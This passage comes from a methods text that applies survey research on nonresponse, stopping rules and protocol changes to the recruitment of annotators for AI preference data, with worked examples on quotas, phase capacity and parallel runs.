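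A developer can deal with a shortage directly by reserving places. If a round has 1,000 places and group C is a fifth of the target population, the developer keeps 200 places for group C, however fast the others fill. At round 2's rates of participation, filling those 200 would take about 2,000 invitations, compared with about 1,100 to fill 500 places for group A. The round will therefore take longer, and someone under pressure to deliver will want to give the empty places to whoever is waiting. The plan for the round should state whether that is allowed, because without a rule the reserved places will probably be released at the first deadline.

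The choice of groups matters as much as the number of places. Following Peytchev, Pratt and Duprey, a developer should reserve places for groups defined by traits related to preferences. If answers to the anchor items differ by religion or trust in institutions but hardly at all by region, filling a regional quota costs money but reduces the bias little.

Higher pay is the obvious way to attract people who find the work not worth their time. The bonus experiment provides little evidence about whether this works, because the bonuses went to interviewers, not respondents. Paying annotators different amounts for the same work according to age, sex or ethnicity may be unlawful, and annotators will resent it if they find out. It is safer to attach the extra money to something anyone can qualify for, such as evening sessions, work in a less common language, or mobile data costs.

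Pay won't bring in people who can't do the task as offered. PRISM required participants to work in English, which excludes many people from any global target population. Translating the instructions is fairly cheap, but the prompts and responses also need to be in the annotator's language. The developer can translate existing pairs, but a clumsy translation may affect which response annotators choose. Alternatively, the model can write new responses in that language, but then annotators are no longer judging the same pairs as everyone else. For anchor items, a careful translation checked by bilingual annotators is probably the better option.

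Some groups rarely use annotation platforms, and changing a platform's settings won't recruit them. Even a sampling frame that looks complete can miss people. *Adapting Sampling and Incentive Strategies to Improve Survey Response* explains that relying only on a list of addresses limits participation by rural Latino adults in the United States, especially migrant farmworkers without stable housing. Older Latino adults also report computer and connection problems that make it hard to take part online. To include these groups, a developer might recruit through employers, churches or community organizations, lend out tablets, or hold sessions in local libraries.

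Surveys have had some success with personal contact of this kind. *Prioritizing low propensity sample members* reports that in-person interviewing can win over people who are unlikely to respond. But higher participation does not necessarily make the results much more accurate. *Case Prioritization in the SIPP* describes an American study of high school students in which more in-person visits to the quarter of the sample least likely to respond lowered the average relative bias by only 0.4%. Before paying for an expensive channel in every round, a developer should try it on a small scale and check whether the new recruits answer the anchor items differently.

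### Vendors, false claims and unrepresentative recruits

Interviewers repeatedly ignored instructions in the survey trials. In one trial that Tourangeau helped run, 53 interviewers received a list of cases chosen by a model and a driving route on some days, and no instructions on others. The cases they worked matched the model's choices 62% of the time with instructions and 52% without. They explained that they had information the system lacked, liked planning their own day, and considered all completed interviews equally good.

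An annotation platform avoids part of this problem, because software can close the places for group A once they are full. But the vendor is in much the same position as the interviewers. It controls who hears about the work, usually earns the same for every comparison, and may see no reason to spend four times as much on a recruit from group C. Interviewers in a telephone study did more of whichever task earned a bonus, so the contract should probably pay more for filling a reserved place than an ordinary one. It should also explain the reason for each target, since a vendor who knows that a group is hard to reach on weekdays can recruit on weekends.

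Any reward for belonging to a scarce group will tempt other people to claim membership. Suppose that 5% of a platform's annotators belong to the group and all of them say so, while 3% of everyone else falsely claims to belong. More than a third of the claims would then be false (2.85 out of every 7.85). The quota would look full, but the developer would be paying a premium for some annotators from groups that were already over-represented.

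The vendor can reduce false claims about background by asking about it before anyone knows which groups are wanted, and by checking new answers against older profiles. Documents would be more reliable, but requiring them could drive away people the developer hopes to reach, such as migrants or members of a persecuted minority. For these groups, an introduction from an organization that already knows them may be better evidence than an uploaded passport.

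Even honest recruits may differ from the rest of their group. The calculation for group C assumed that the 250 new annotators chose the blunter response 30% of the time, like the group as a whole. If the members who join a technology platform are more like group A and choose it 50% of the time, the bias falls to only 5.9 points instead of 4.4. R would be 0.79 in both cases. This risk is greatest when a few people fill a small group's whole quota, so the cap on each person's work should also apply within reserved places.

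A developer can recruit the group through two unrelated channels and compare the answers. If members found through a platform and members found through a community organization answer the anchor items similarly, the developer has some reason to trust both channels. If their answers differ, adding more people from the cheaper channel won't show which is closer to the truth. The developer needs members of that group in the reference sample to find out.

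## Deciding when a protocol has nothing more to add

As staff put more effort into recruiting people under one protocol, an estimate approaches a limiting value, which may or may not be right. Groves and Heeringa use the term "phase capacity" for the point at which the estimate stops changing. Further effort under that protocol costs money without changing any conclusion, so a developer that recognizes this point can save the rest of its recruitment budget for a different protocol.

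### The call limit in the NSFG

In phase 1 of the NSFG's Cycle 6, when interviewers could call on a household as often as they liked, staff plotted two lines by call number for each key statistic, such as the share of women who had ever had sexual intercourse. The cumulative line showed the estimate from everyone interviewed up to a given call, and the call-specific line showed the estimate from only those interviewed on that call. The call-specific line became erratic at high call numbers because few interviews took place that late. If it moved steadily in one direction over the first ten calls, staff checked whether the cumulative line was moving enough to matter. They judged an estimate stable, without a statistical test, if they thought more calls would not change the substantive conclusion.

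Most of the key estimates were stable by 10 to 14 calls. Limiting calls to that number eliminated up to 9% of the calls made to find out whether anyone eligible lived at an address. At 4.2 minutes per call, the limit saved roughly 800 to 1,000 interviewer hours, or about $20,000 to $25,000 at the hourly cost Groves and Heeringa give for another survey.

A cumulative line can flatten for two different reasons, because

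change in the estimate = (new respondents' share of all respondents) × (new respondents' average − earlier respondents' average)

Groves and Heeringa suggest that late calls mostly bring in more of the same kinds of people, which makes the second factor small. The first factor also shrinks, because each new wave of responses is usually smaller than the last. Lewis, in *Testing for Phase Capacity in Surveys with Multiple Waves of Nonrespondent Follow-Up*, describes a web survey of US federal employees with weekly reminders. In one agency, the tenth wave supplied 379 of 8,687 responses, or 4.4%. Even a 10-point difference between those people's answers and everyone else's would have moved the overall estimate by only 0.4 points.

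An estimate can also settle and later start to move again. Groves and Heeringa therefore recommend allowing a large number of calls in phase 1, at least for part of the sample, so that staff can see what happens after the apparent plateau.

### Leading indicators

Staff can't watch every estimate, and some are much more sensitive than others to people missing from the data. A leading indicator is a statistic chosen because it should be the last to settle. If it has stopped changing, the others probably have too.

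Groves and colleagues chose an indicator for people who are never at home by considering what keeps interviewers from reaching them. It was the percentage of households in which one person lives alone, has a job outside the home, and has a locked entrance or an answering machine. In a series of telephone surveys, this percentage rose from 2.2% after one call to 3.12% after ten and 3.15% after 15, so its value after ten calls was 99% of its value after 15. The surveys' key estimates were all less sensitive to the number of calls.

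This indicator works for people who are hard to reach, but it may stop changing while people who dislike surveys are still missing. A developer therefore needs an indicator for each likely reason for absence. It could track the share of annotators who work full time and have young children if the obstacle is time, or the share who distrust technology companies if the obstacle is distrust.

### Tests of early stopping

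Many survey estimates settle early. In *Fieldwork effort, response rate, and the distribution of survey outcomes*, Sturgis, Williams and colleagues examined 541 questions from six British face-to-face surveys. After one call, when between 7% and 22% of the sample had responded, the results were on average 1.6 percentage points from their final values. The average difference fell to 0.7 points after three calls and 0.4 after five. Four questions were more than 4 points off after one call. Two were about internet use, one was about hours spent away from home and one was about visits to the pub. The last two would have made good leading indicators, since they concern how often people are out.

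Sturgis and colleagues say they did not measure nonresponse bias. They compared early results with the final sample, which was itself missing 24% to 46% of the people selected. The early respondents also belong to the final sample, so the two figures tend to converge even if both are wrong. Interviewers who know they can make only five calls may also concentrate on the easiest households, so imposing a real limit could produce different results.

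Lundquist and Särndal, in *Aspects of Responsive Design for the Swedish Living Conditions Survey*, had a better benchmark, because population registers held some true values for the whole sample of 8,220 people. They calculated the error in three weighted estimates as a percentage of the full-sample figure:

| Stage of the 2009 survey | Response rate | Receives sickness allowance | Income | Employed | R |
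| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After 1 call | 12.8% | 10.5% | −0.05% | −1.3% | 0.90 |
| After 3 calls | 32.8% | 1.6% | −0.4% | 0.2% | 0.79 |
| After 8 calls | 53.0% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.76 |
| End of ordinary fieldwork | 60.4% | −0.9% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.75 |
| End of follow-up | 67.4% | −3.6% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 0.74 |

The three-week follow-up used the same procedures as the ordinary fieldwork and increased two of the three errors. According to *Science and survey management*, Lundquist and Särndal's fuller 2013 study found that bias was lowest after five to ten calls. The earlier figures suggest that estimates of income and employment were most accurate even sooner.

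The falling R is weaker evidence against the extra calls than the errors in the register variables are. R tends to be high when few people have responded. The coefficient of variation, which allows for this, improved from 0.38 after one call to 0.19 at the end.

Lundquist and Särndal also worked out what would have happened if staff had stopped calling groups with high response rates. They divided the sample into eight groups by education, home ownership and country of birth, then deleted the later interviews from any group that had reached a 65% response rate at either of two checkpoints. This would have saved 8.2% of the calls and cut the error for sickness allowance from 3.6% to 1.6%, with little effect on the other two. In the 2013 study, stopping each group as soon as it reached 50% gave the best-balanced sample and saved more than a third of the calls.

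These gains came from interviewing fewer of the willing people, so the sample was smaller. But the calculation leaves out a possible benefit, because staff could have used the saved calls on the groups that were behind. In the 65% version, the least responsive group reached only 44.6% by the end.

The Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which interviews US households repeatedly, adopted nearly the opposite rule in 2017. Interviewers lost a case if it had a low predicted chance of success and had already received too many visits, generally six. A supervisor could return the case if it looked promising, but usually closed it. The rule saved 8,500 visits. However, giving up on the least likely respondents can make a sample less representative, and we can't tell whether that happened from the number of visits saved.

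*An experimental evaluation of a stopping rule aimed at maximizing cost-quality trade-offs* (2023) reports a randomized experiment in the 2020 Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans. The experiment compared a rule that stopped work on cases expected to be difficult with a new rule that weighed each case's predicted cost against its effect on data quality. When the predictions drew on past data, the new rule produced better data for about the same cost. Without past data, it saved more money but slightly reduced quality. A difficult case may be worth its cost, so difficulty alone is a poor reason to stop pursuing it.

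### A formal stopping rule

Wagner (2009), in *Stopping Rules for Surveys*, observed that Groves and Heeringa had explained when to change strategy but had left open when to stop. Wagner and Raghunathan proposed an answer in *A new stopping rule for surveys* (2010). Their rule estimates whether the people still missing are likely to change the result:

1. Using the people who have responded, fit a model that predicts answers from traits known for everyone in the sample.
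2. Fill in, or impute, a predicted answer for each missing person, and average the real and predicted answers. Call the result e₁.
3. Estimate how many of the missing people would respond if collection continued.
4. Work out the average after those people have responded, with predictions only for the rest. Call this e₂.
5. Choose a difference too small to matter, and stop if e₁ and e₂ are very likely to be closer than that.

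Zipf and Valliant, in *Deciding When to Stop*, set out the formulas. If the predictions for people who never respond stay the same, they cancel out, leaving

e₁ − e₂ = (sum of predicted minus actual answers among the new respondents) / (sample size)

Suppose a developer invites 1,000 people and 600 respond, 60% of whom choose the more cautious response. If the model has no useful traits to predict from, it gives everyone else a 60% chance of choosing the same way. If 100 more people would respond, the difference between e₁ and e₂ has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) / 1,000, or about 0.5 points. The chance that the difference stays below 1 point is about 96%, so the developer would probably stop. If 200 more would respond, that chance falls to 85%.

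If only 10 more people would respond, stopping is almost certain under the rule. That is correct in that this protocol can't change the estimate much, but 390 people would still be missing.

The calculation also assumes that missing people would answer like respondents with the same traits. If the missing 400 would choose the cautious response only 40% of the time, the true figure is 52%, but the developer would stop collecting data with an estimate of 60%.

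Paiva and Reiter (2018), in *Stop or Continue Data Collection*, do not assume that people who haven't responded resemble those who have. They create several complete versions of the data, each based on a different guess about how the two groups differ. From each version they draw hypothetical follow-up samples of various sizes, impute the answers that are still missing, and compare the accuracy of the results with the cost of the follow-up.

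They tried this on concrete manufacturers in the 2007 US Census of Manufactures. When the missing firms resembled the others, following up half of them reduced the average error in the estimates from about 25% to 14%. When the missing firms were mostly small or mostly large, the error was at least 100% without follow-up, but following up a quarter or half of them brought it down to about the same level as in the first case. Following up more than half seemed unlikely to be worth the cost in any of the cases.

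Every firm in the simulated follow-up responded, which is unrealistic. The data also can't show which guess about the missing firms is right. Still, a developer who uses the method must state how different the missing people would have to be for stopping to be a mistake.

### False stability and repeated checks

Rao, Glickman and Glynn proposed an earlier rule, which Lewis tested on the federal employee survey. After each wave, staff impute the missing answers twice, once with the new wave's data and once without, and declare phase capacity if the two resulting estimates don't differ significantly.

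Lewis applied the rule to seven questions about job satisfaction in each of three agencies. For 19 of the 21 estimates, the rule led to stopping after the second wave, the earliest it could be applied. Measured satisfaction kept rising in later waves, and 20 of the estimates at the stopping point were below their final values, by as much as 3.3 points. Lewis's own version of the rule, which used weighting instead of imputation, led to stopping as late as the fifth wave and gave estimates within 1.7 points of their final values.

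The weakness is that staff stop when they fail to detect a change, and a small sample makes changes hard to detect. With Lewis's version, the agency with a sample of about 1,000 usually stopped sooner than the two with about 17,000, although its estimates seemed to be rising just as much. Wagner and Raghunathan's rule handles small samples better because it requires a high probability that the change is small before staff stop.

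Repeated checks make it more likely that staff will mistake a changing estimate for a stable one. Suppose an estimate is still changing and each weekly test has a 60% chance of detecting the change. The chance of detecting it five weeks in a row is 8%, so staff who stop the first time a test finds no change have a 92% chance of stopping too soon by the fifth test. If they wait for two such results in a row, the chance of still collecting data after five tests rises to 57%. Setting a minimum number of waves and keeping a random part of the sample open after collection appears complete also help.

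### A rule for preference data

A developer can apply the same reasoning to anchor items, which are the same in every batch. The rule below applies to each group separately, since opposite movements in two groups can leave the overall average unchanged:

1. Before the round, choose the groups, the anchor items, a tolerance and a minimum number of batches.
2. After each batch, average the anchor answers of the group's new annotators. Leave out anyone who has already taken part, because more answers from the same people can't reveal whether new people would answer differently.
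3. Compare that average with the average for the group's earlier annotators, and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference.
4. If the whole interval lies within the tolerance for two batches in a row, and the leading indicators have settled, change the protocol for that group.
5. If too few new people join for the interval to be that narrow, change the protocol anyway, and record that it ran out of people before the answers settled.

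Take a tolerance of 5 points and a group with 200 annotators so far, who choose the cautious response 58% of the time on average. If individual annotators' averages have a standard deviation of 15 points, three further batches of 50 people might look like this:

| Batch | New annotators | Earlier annotators | Difference | 90% interval | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 52% | 58.0% | −6.0 points | −9.9 to −2.1 | Continue |
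| 6 | 56% | 56.8% | −0.8 points | −4.6 to 3.0 | Wait for another batch |
| 7 | 57% | 56.7% | 0.3 points | −3.4 to 4.1 | Change the protocol |

Comparing new annotators with earlier ones avoids the main weakness of a cumulative line, which flattens as the total grows. But if batch 7 had brought in only 15 people, the interval would have extended about 6.5 points on each side, and the group could not have passed even with a difference of zero.

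The numbers are illustrative, and a tolerance of 5 points is loose. Batches of 50 new people would rarely meet a tighter one, so a developer that needs more precision should use larger batches.

### When accuracy levels off

In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) contrast surveys, which fix the sample size in advance, with active learning, a machine learning method in which a model helps choose the items that people label next. In active learning, collection stops when accuracy levels off or the budget runs out.

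A reward model's accuracy is usually measured as how often it predicts the annotator's choice in comparisons held out of training. If those comparisons come from the same pool of annotators as the training data, a plateau in accuracy means only that more data from them no longer helps predict their choices. The annotators may be too inconsistent to predict any better, or the reward model may be too limited to learn more.

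This rule helps a developer decide how many comparisons to collect, but not whether to recruit different people. Accuracy may keep rising while the same few people supply all the data. It may also level off while each new batch of annotators still answers the anchor items differently from the last. The developer should therefore check both whether accuracy is still rising and whether new annotators answer differently.

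### Stable but wrong

An estimate can pass all of these tests and still be wrong. In the three-group example, 56% of the population prefers the blunter response, but the groups' unequal participation in round 1 makes the figure among annotators 59.7%. Inviting more people at the same rates of participation only makes the wrong answer more precise:

| People invited | Annotators | Expected result | 95% interval |
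| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 330 | 59.7% | 54.4% to 65.0% |
| 10,000 | 3,300 | 59.7% | 58.0% to 61.4% |
| 100,000 | 33,000 | 59.7% | 59.2% to 60.2% |

Accuracy has the same problem. A reward model that always predicted the blunter response would correctly predict 59.7% of these annotators' choices, but only 56% of the target population's.

Estimating each group separately would help here, because each estimate would settle at the group's true value and weighting could then recover the 56%. But if the members of group C who join choose the blunter response 50% of the time, when the rate for the whole group is 30%, the estimate for group C will settle at 50% and the weighted total at 60%.

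In real surveys, settled estimates have moved when the protocol changed. The proportion of women who had had sexual intercourse was one of the statistics that NSFG staff used to set the call limit. Yet this proportion was higher among the women who took part in phase 3, which offered higher payments, than among those in the first two phases. Phase 3 attracted more people over 20, whom the earlier protocol had under-represented.

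*Science and survey management* describes a similar result from a telephone survey about crime by Peytchev, Baxter and Carley-Baxter. Including people who needed six or more calls did not significantly change the estimates. The researchers then cut the questionnaire from 30 minutes to 14 and offered larger payments, some in advance. The men who responded to the new protocol reported significantly less crime against them on four of six measures, though the evidence for women was weaker. The effect on the estimates was generally under two percentage points. Some of the difference may have come from the shorter questionnaire, which could have changed how people answered as well as who took part.

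Stability is therefore a reason to change the protocol, and a developer should reserve enough money to try at least one other protocol that appeals to different people. Lewis points out that ending collection is also a legitimate response to phase capacity, and it may be the only response a developer can afford. A developer who ends collection should report that the protocol had nothing more to add, without claiming that its annotators represent the target population.

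## Testing and switching protocols without losing comparability

A developer that has exhausted one protocol can't be sure that the next will be better. Groves and Heeringa recommend testing the alternatives early, on random parts of the sample, while there is still time and money to choose between them.

### Randomized tests in an early phase

The National Comorbidity Survey Replication, a US survey of mental disorders, tested whether to interview one adult per household or two. In a random quarter of the households with at least two eligible adults, the interviewers' software also selected a second person. An interview with the second adult took 4.7 further calls on average, compared with 7.2 for the first. More than 18% of second adults took part on the same visit as the first, and interviewers reached more of them by telephone. The response rate was also slightly higher, at 72.1% against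 70.9%.

The drawback of interviewing two people in the same home is that they tend to be alike, so the second interview adds less information than one in another home would. Groves and Heeringa estimate that, for samples of about the same size, the two-person design raised the variance of the estimates by 10–15% for mental disorders and by as much as 33% for demographic traits. The researchers decided not to extend the two-person design.

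Two interviews in one home took 11.9 calls, or about 6 each, so the same number of calls would yield about 21% more interviews. This gain slightly outweighs the extra variance for mental disorders, but not for demographic traits. Calls are only part of the cost of an interview, so the real saving was smaller.

Adults interviewed second reported more lifetime depression than those interviewed first (16.1% compared with 13.4%). This was the only significant difference among many comparisons, so it may be due to chance, but some people may have answered differently after hearing about the first interview.

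A developer can run the same kind of test in the first week of a round. It could randomly assign invitations to two levels of pay, then compare the cost per annotator, the mix of people who join and their answers to the anchor items. Random assignment is essential because if everyone gets the old pay in week one and the new pay in week two, the developer can't separate the effect of pay from whatever else changed between the weeks.

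### Protocols that reach different people

Two protocols used one after the other may work better than either alone. Groves and Heeringa call design features complementary if together they produce less error than other combinations would, for instance because they appeal to different people. A telephone call may reach somebody behind a locked entrance, and a personal visit may persuade somebody who ignores calls.

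They designed phase 3 of the NSFG's Cycle 6 on this principle, after studying whom the first two phases had missed. Teenagers had responded more than older people, probably because $40 meant more to them, so staff raised the payment for adults. Fewer households had completed the short screening interview than in similar earlier surveys. Staff therefore sent $5 in advance to those that had not, and more often let one person answer the screening questions for another. Interviewers' success had also varied widely, so only the most productive continued.

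Response rates became more even across 18 groups defined by age, sex, and race or ethnicity, with their coefficient of variation falling from 7.6% to 4.4%. Part of this fall came from the higher average response rate, but the standard deviation also fell, from roughly 4.9 percentage points to 3.5, if the average group responded at about the overall rate. The improvement is real, but phase 3 had no control group and changed everything at once, so nobody can tell which feature caused it. A developer that copied phase 3 would not know which expensive feature it could drop.

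A new protocol can reduce the work per interview, even though the people still missing are usually the hardest to recruit. In the Chicago Mind and Body Survey, interviewers' time fell from 19.2 hours per interview to 15.4 when the payment rose from $60 to $100. This comparison overstates the benefit of the higher payment, because staff kept in the sample everyone whom interviewers considered likely to cooperate but only half of the others. When a third phase offered $150, the time rose to 19.9 hours.

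The telephone survey about crime described earlier is a more direct comparison of extra effort with a new protocol. Extra calls under the first protocol made no significant difference, but Peytchev, Baxter and Carley-Baxter (2009) found in *Not All Survey Effort is Equal* that people who responded to the second protocol differed on five of 12 measures. According to *Science and survey management*, only 9.8% of the people approached in the second phase took part, which raised the combined response rate from 28.5% to 35.5%.

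Those differences probably came mostly from who was answering rather than from the shorter questionnaire. Men who refused at first but later took part in phase 1 answered the long questionnaire and, like the men in phase 2, reported significantly less crime on four of six measures. However, reluctant people may also give hurried answers whatever the questionnaire. Giving the long version to a random part of the phase 2 sample would have helped to show whether the questionnaire's length affected the answers.

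Changing protocol can reduce the error from nonresponse but add error to the answers. *Following Up with Nonrespondents via Mode Switch and Shortened Questionnaire* (Sakshaug and Eckman, 2017) therefore evaluated both kinds of error and their total in an economic survey.

### How the design of the task changes answers

The tweet-labeling experiment mentioned earlier shows how much the arrangement of the screen can matter. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American annotators to five versions of one task. Every version used the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions:

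| Version | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

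Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common design because it takes the fewest clicks. Models trained on the five sets of labels differed modestly in balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on tweets with the label and tweets without it). When tested on labels from all the versions, they ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech.

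Kern and colleagues argue that if all five versions are equally valid, such effects are a form of "researcher-induced concept drift". A developer that rearranged its screens between rounds could shift a result by 7 points even with the same annotators, which is enough to trigger the 5-point alarm in the plan above.

The size of these effects is hard to predict. Kern and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which annotators labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. In their own experiment, the gap was only 1.4 points. A developer therefore can't take a correction from published research and has to measure the effect in its own task.

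Beck and others found in 2024 that the order of items also affects annotators' judgments. Eckman and colleagues list three possible reasons: an item can pull the next judgment toward it, push it away by contrast, or leave the annotator more tired. Showing items in random order spreads these effects evenly across items, but fatigue still affects the average, so a developer should also keep sessions the same length in every round.

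Switching from comparisons to ratings is a bigger change. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data, rating each response from 1 to 5 and, at another time, choosing between the two. Agreement between annotators was similar, at 59% for the comparisons and 54% for preferences inferred from the ratings. But the same person expressed the same preference in both formats only 60% of the time. In 12% of cases their preference reversed, and in the rest they favored one response in one format and tied the two in the other.

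Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats may measure different things. That is possible, but nobody in the experiment answered in the same format twice, so ordinary inconsistency may explain much of the disagreement. In the small retest described earlier, people repeated only 68% of their choices when the format stayed the same.

More recently, in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 annotators to assign themes to excerpts from community conversations, with or without labels suggested by an AI model. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made annotators more confident and significantly changed the distribution of labels. Models also scored higher when they were judged against the assisted labels.

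When a protocol changes, there is a serious risk of mistaking a shift in annotators' opinions for better preference data. Suppose a developer begins to show annotators an AI-written critique of each response. Annotators may adopt some of the judgments in the critiques, and a reward model that scores responses in line with those judgments will then predict their choices better. The developer would see accuracy rise and might conclude that the data had improved.

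In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People with favorable attitudes to AI accepted more wrong figures than skeptics did. Annotators who had to supply the right value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so the requirement hardly changed overall accuracy. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of annotators had no clear effect.

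The experiment can't show how far suggestions sway opinions, because every participant saw suggestions and each figure was either right or wrong. The effect of extra work probably does carry over to preference annotation. If annotators have to write an explanation whenever they mark both responses as bad, they will probably choose that option less often.

### Running two protocols side by side

Statistical offices have to change long-running surveys without making it look as if the country has changed. In *Quality procedures for survey transitions*, van den Brakel, Smith and Compton (2008) explain how they do it:

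1. Pilot the new design until it is final. Otherwise the test will measure the effect of a design that nobody goes on to use.
2. Divide the sample at random and run the old and new designs at the same time, so that any real change in the population affects both.
3. Subtract the old result from the new one. The difference is the break, also called the discontinuity.
4. Adjust the earlier or later results for the break, and publish its size and uncertainty.

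The Netherlands followed this approach when a new survey, the Security Monitor, was due to replace an older telephone survey about the police. The two ran in parallel for two years. Among people who had been in contact with the police, the share satisfied with how they were treated was:

| Year | Old survey | New survey | Break |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 61.8% | 52.4% | −9.4 points |
| 2006 | 63.4% | 55.1% | −8.3 points |

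If the old survey had stopped after 2005 and the new one had started in 2006, satisfaction would have appeared to fall by almost 7 points, although both surveys show that it rose slightly.

The right way to randomize depends on what is changing. For a new screen layout, the developer can wait until people have joined and then assign them to the old or new version. For a new payment or recruitment message, it has to randomize the invitations, because the protocol affects who joins. If both are changing, it can do both. Suppose that the shares choosing the more cautious response are:

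| | Old screen | New screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old recruitment | 60% | 64% |
| New recruitment | 55% | 59% |

The new recruitment lowered the result by 5 points and the new screen raised it by 4, so the result went from 60% under the complete old protocol to 59% under the complete new one. Comparing only those two figures would miss both effects. The developer needs to know them separately, because a different mix of people may call for different weights, but a change in how the same people answer does not.

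Testing the two changes together doesn't have to take more annotators. With 500 people in each of the four combinations, each change can still be tested by comparing 1,000 people with 1,000. Van den Brakel and colleagues warn that such designs are hard to run with interviewers, because the number of combinations grows quickly, and that most offices test all the changes as one package instead. An annotation platform can assign the combinations automatically. But finding out whether the new screen affects new recruits differently from old ones would take far more people.

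### How large a break the test can detect

If each annotator gives one answer and the true share is p, the standard error of the break is

√(p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of annotators under the old and new protocols. With 1,000 in each and a share near 50%, this is √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000), or 2.2 percentage points. A break has to look larger than 4.4 points (1.96 × 2.2) to be significant at the usual 95% level. A true break of exactly that size would be missed half the time, because chance is as likely to make it look smaller as larger. For an 80% chance of detection, the true break has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 6.3 points:

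| Annotators under old protocol | Annotators under new protocol | Standard error | Break detected 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.2 points | 6.3 points |
| 4,400 | 4,400 | 1.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 1,800 | 200 | 3.7 points | 10.4 points |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 1.7 points | 4.7 points |

Halving the detectable break takes roughly four times as many people. If a developer has 1,000 annotators per protocol and finds no significant break, it should therefore report that a break of several points remains possible. Van den Brakel and colleagues see a case for adjusting for a small break even when it isn't significant, since the best estimate of it may not be zero.

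Anchor items make the test much more sensitive. Suppose everyone answers 20 of them and annotators' averages have a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the earlier stopping example. With 1,000 people per protocol, the standard error of the break in the average is 15 × √(2/1,000), or 0.7 points, so the developer can reliably detect a break of about 2 points, or about 6 points with only 100 people per protocol. The test detects only a break in the average, so breaks in opposite directions on different items can cancel out.

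A particular question can also have far fewer respondents than the whole survey. The new Dutch survey had about 5,200 respondents in 2005, but only those who had dealt with the police could say how satisfied they were. The standard error for satisfaction was 1.4 points, about what 1,200 independent answers would give. A developer concerned about medical advice should likewise count only the annotators who judged medical items.

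### Adjusting earlier results

The simplest adjustment adds the break to every earlier result, but it can produce impossible figures. If the new protocol raises a share from 60% to 66%, adding 6 points to an earlier result of 97% gives 103%. For percentages, van den Brakel and colleagues instead shrink the adjustment as the result approaches 0% or 100%:

adjusted result = y + break × y(1 − y) / (y₀(1 − y₀))

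Here y is the result to be adjusted, and y₀ is the old protocol's result during the parallel run. The 97% then becomes 97.7%.

The Dutch surveys offered a rare chance to check the method. In 2005 the break was −9.37 points and the old survey's result was 61.75%. Applying the formula to the old survey's 63.40% in 2006 gives

63.40 − 9.37 × (0.6340 × 0.3660) / (0.6175 × 0.3825) = 54.2%

The new survey's actual result was 55.1%, well within the margin of error, so the break was fairly stable for a year. But van den Brakel and colleagues caution that the assumption of a stable break becomes more doubtful as time passes after the parallel run. For preference data, the assumption may fail sooner. If attitudes to AI affect how people respond to a new screen, the break will change when the pool of annotators changes.

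Any error in the estimated break also shifts every adjusted result in the same direction. Averaging adjusted rounds won't remove it, so the developer should include it in the margin of error for any comparison across the switch.

The adjustment works for totals and averages, such as the results on anchor items. It can't correct individual comparisons in the training data, because the developer can't tell from a 4-point break which choices would have been different. The developer should therefore record the protocol used for each comparison, so that it can account for the difference when combining the rounds.

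### When a full parallel run costs too much

A common compromise is to start the new protocol on a small scale. When the Netherlands redesigned its National Travel Survey in 1998, 13,000 of the 14,650 addresses sampled each month received the old design for the first half of the year, and 1,650 received the new one. Over the second half, the proportions gradually reversed. Staff gained experience with the new design and could still have published results from the old one if the new one had failed. The response rate under the old design had dropped to about 55%, and under the new one it was more than 70%.

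Running a small overlap for longer can compensate for its size. A developer with 2,000 new annotators a week could assign 10% of them to the new protocol. After one week, it could reliably detect only a break of more than 10 points. After five weeks, it would have 9,000 people under the old protocol and 1,000 under the new one, and could detect a break of just under 5 points. This assumes that both protocols stay fixed for all five weeks.

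Preference data also allow a cheaper way to overlap the old and new protocols. Once most annotators have moved to the new protocol, a small random group can continue under the old one and judge only anchor items. The developer loses little information this way, since only the anchor items stay the same between rounds.

The developer could also estimate one overall break and apply it to each group. Van den Brakel and colleagues tried this with 25 Dutch police regions, using the national break from 2005 to predict each region's result in 2006. Only one prediction was significantly wrong, about as many as would be expected by chance. But the gap between a region's predicted and actual results typically had a standard error of about 5 points, so the check could have missed sizable regional differences. Beck and colleagues' findings are a reason for caution where groups differ in their attitudes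 to AI.

If the old and new protocols don't overlap, analysts can look for a jump in the results at the switch. This requires a long series and the assumption that nothing else changed at the same time. Dutch statisticians had to rely on this method for crime figures because the old survey had ended for lack of money. Their estimate of the jump in reported property offences grew by more than 40% when they added one more year of data. Statistics Netherlands later combined two methods for its Labour Force Survey, using a parallel run limited to the first wave of interviews and a statistical model of the whole series.

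A developer that changes its AI model every round has no long, undisturbed series to analyze. It could compare the gap between its annotators and the reference sample before and after switching protocols, but other changes in the annotator pool would also affect that gap. Even a small overlap between the old and new protocols is therefore much better than none.

### Choosing the more valid protocol

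A parallel run measures how far two protocols differ, but the developer still has to decide which is closer to the truth. In the police surveys, the new result was more credible partly because the old survey had left out everyone without a listed telephone number. These people had a lower opinion of the police, and young people and ethnic minorities were over-represented among them. The Dutch interior ministry still kept the old survey for another year because it needed comparable results to evaluate police performance.

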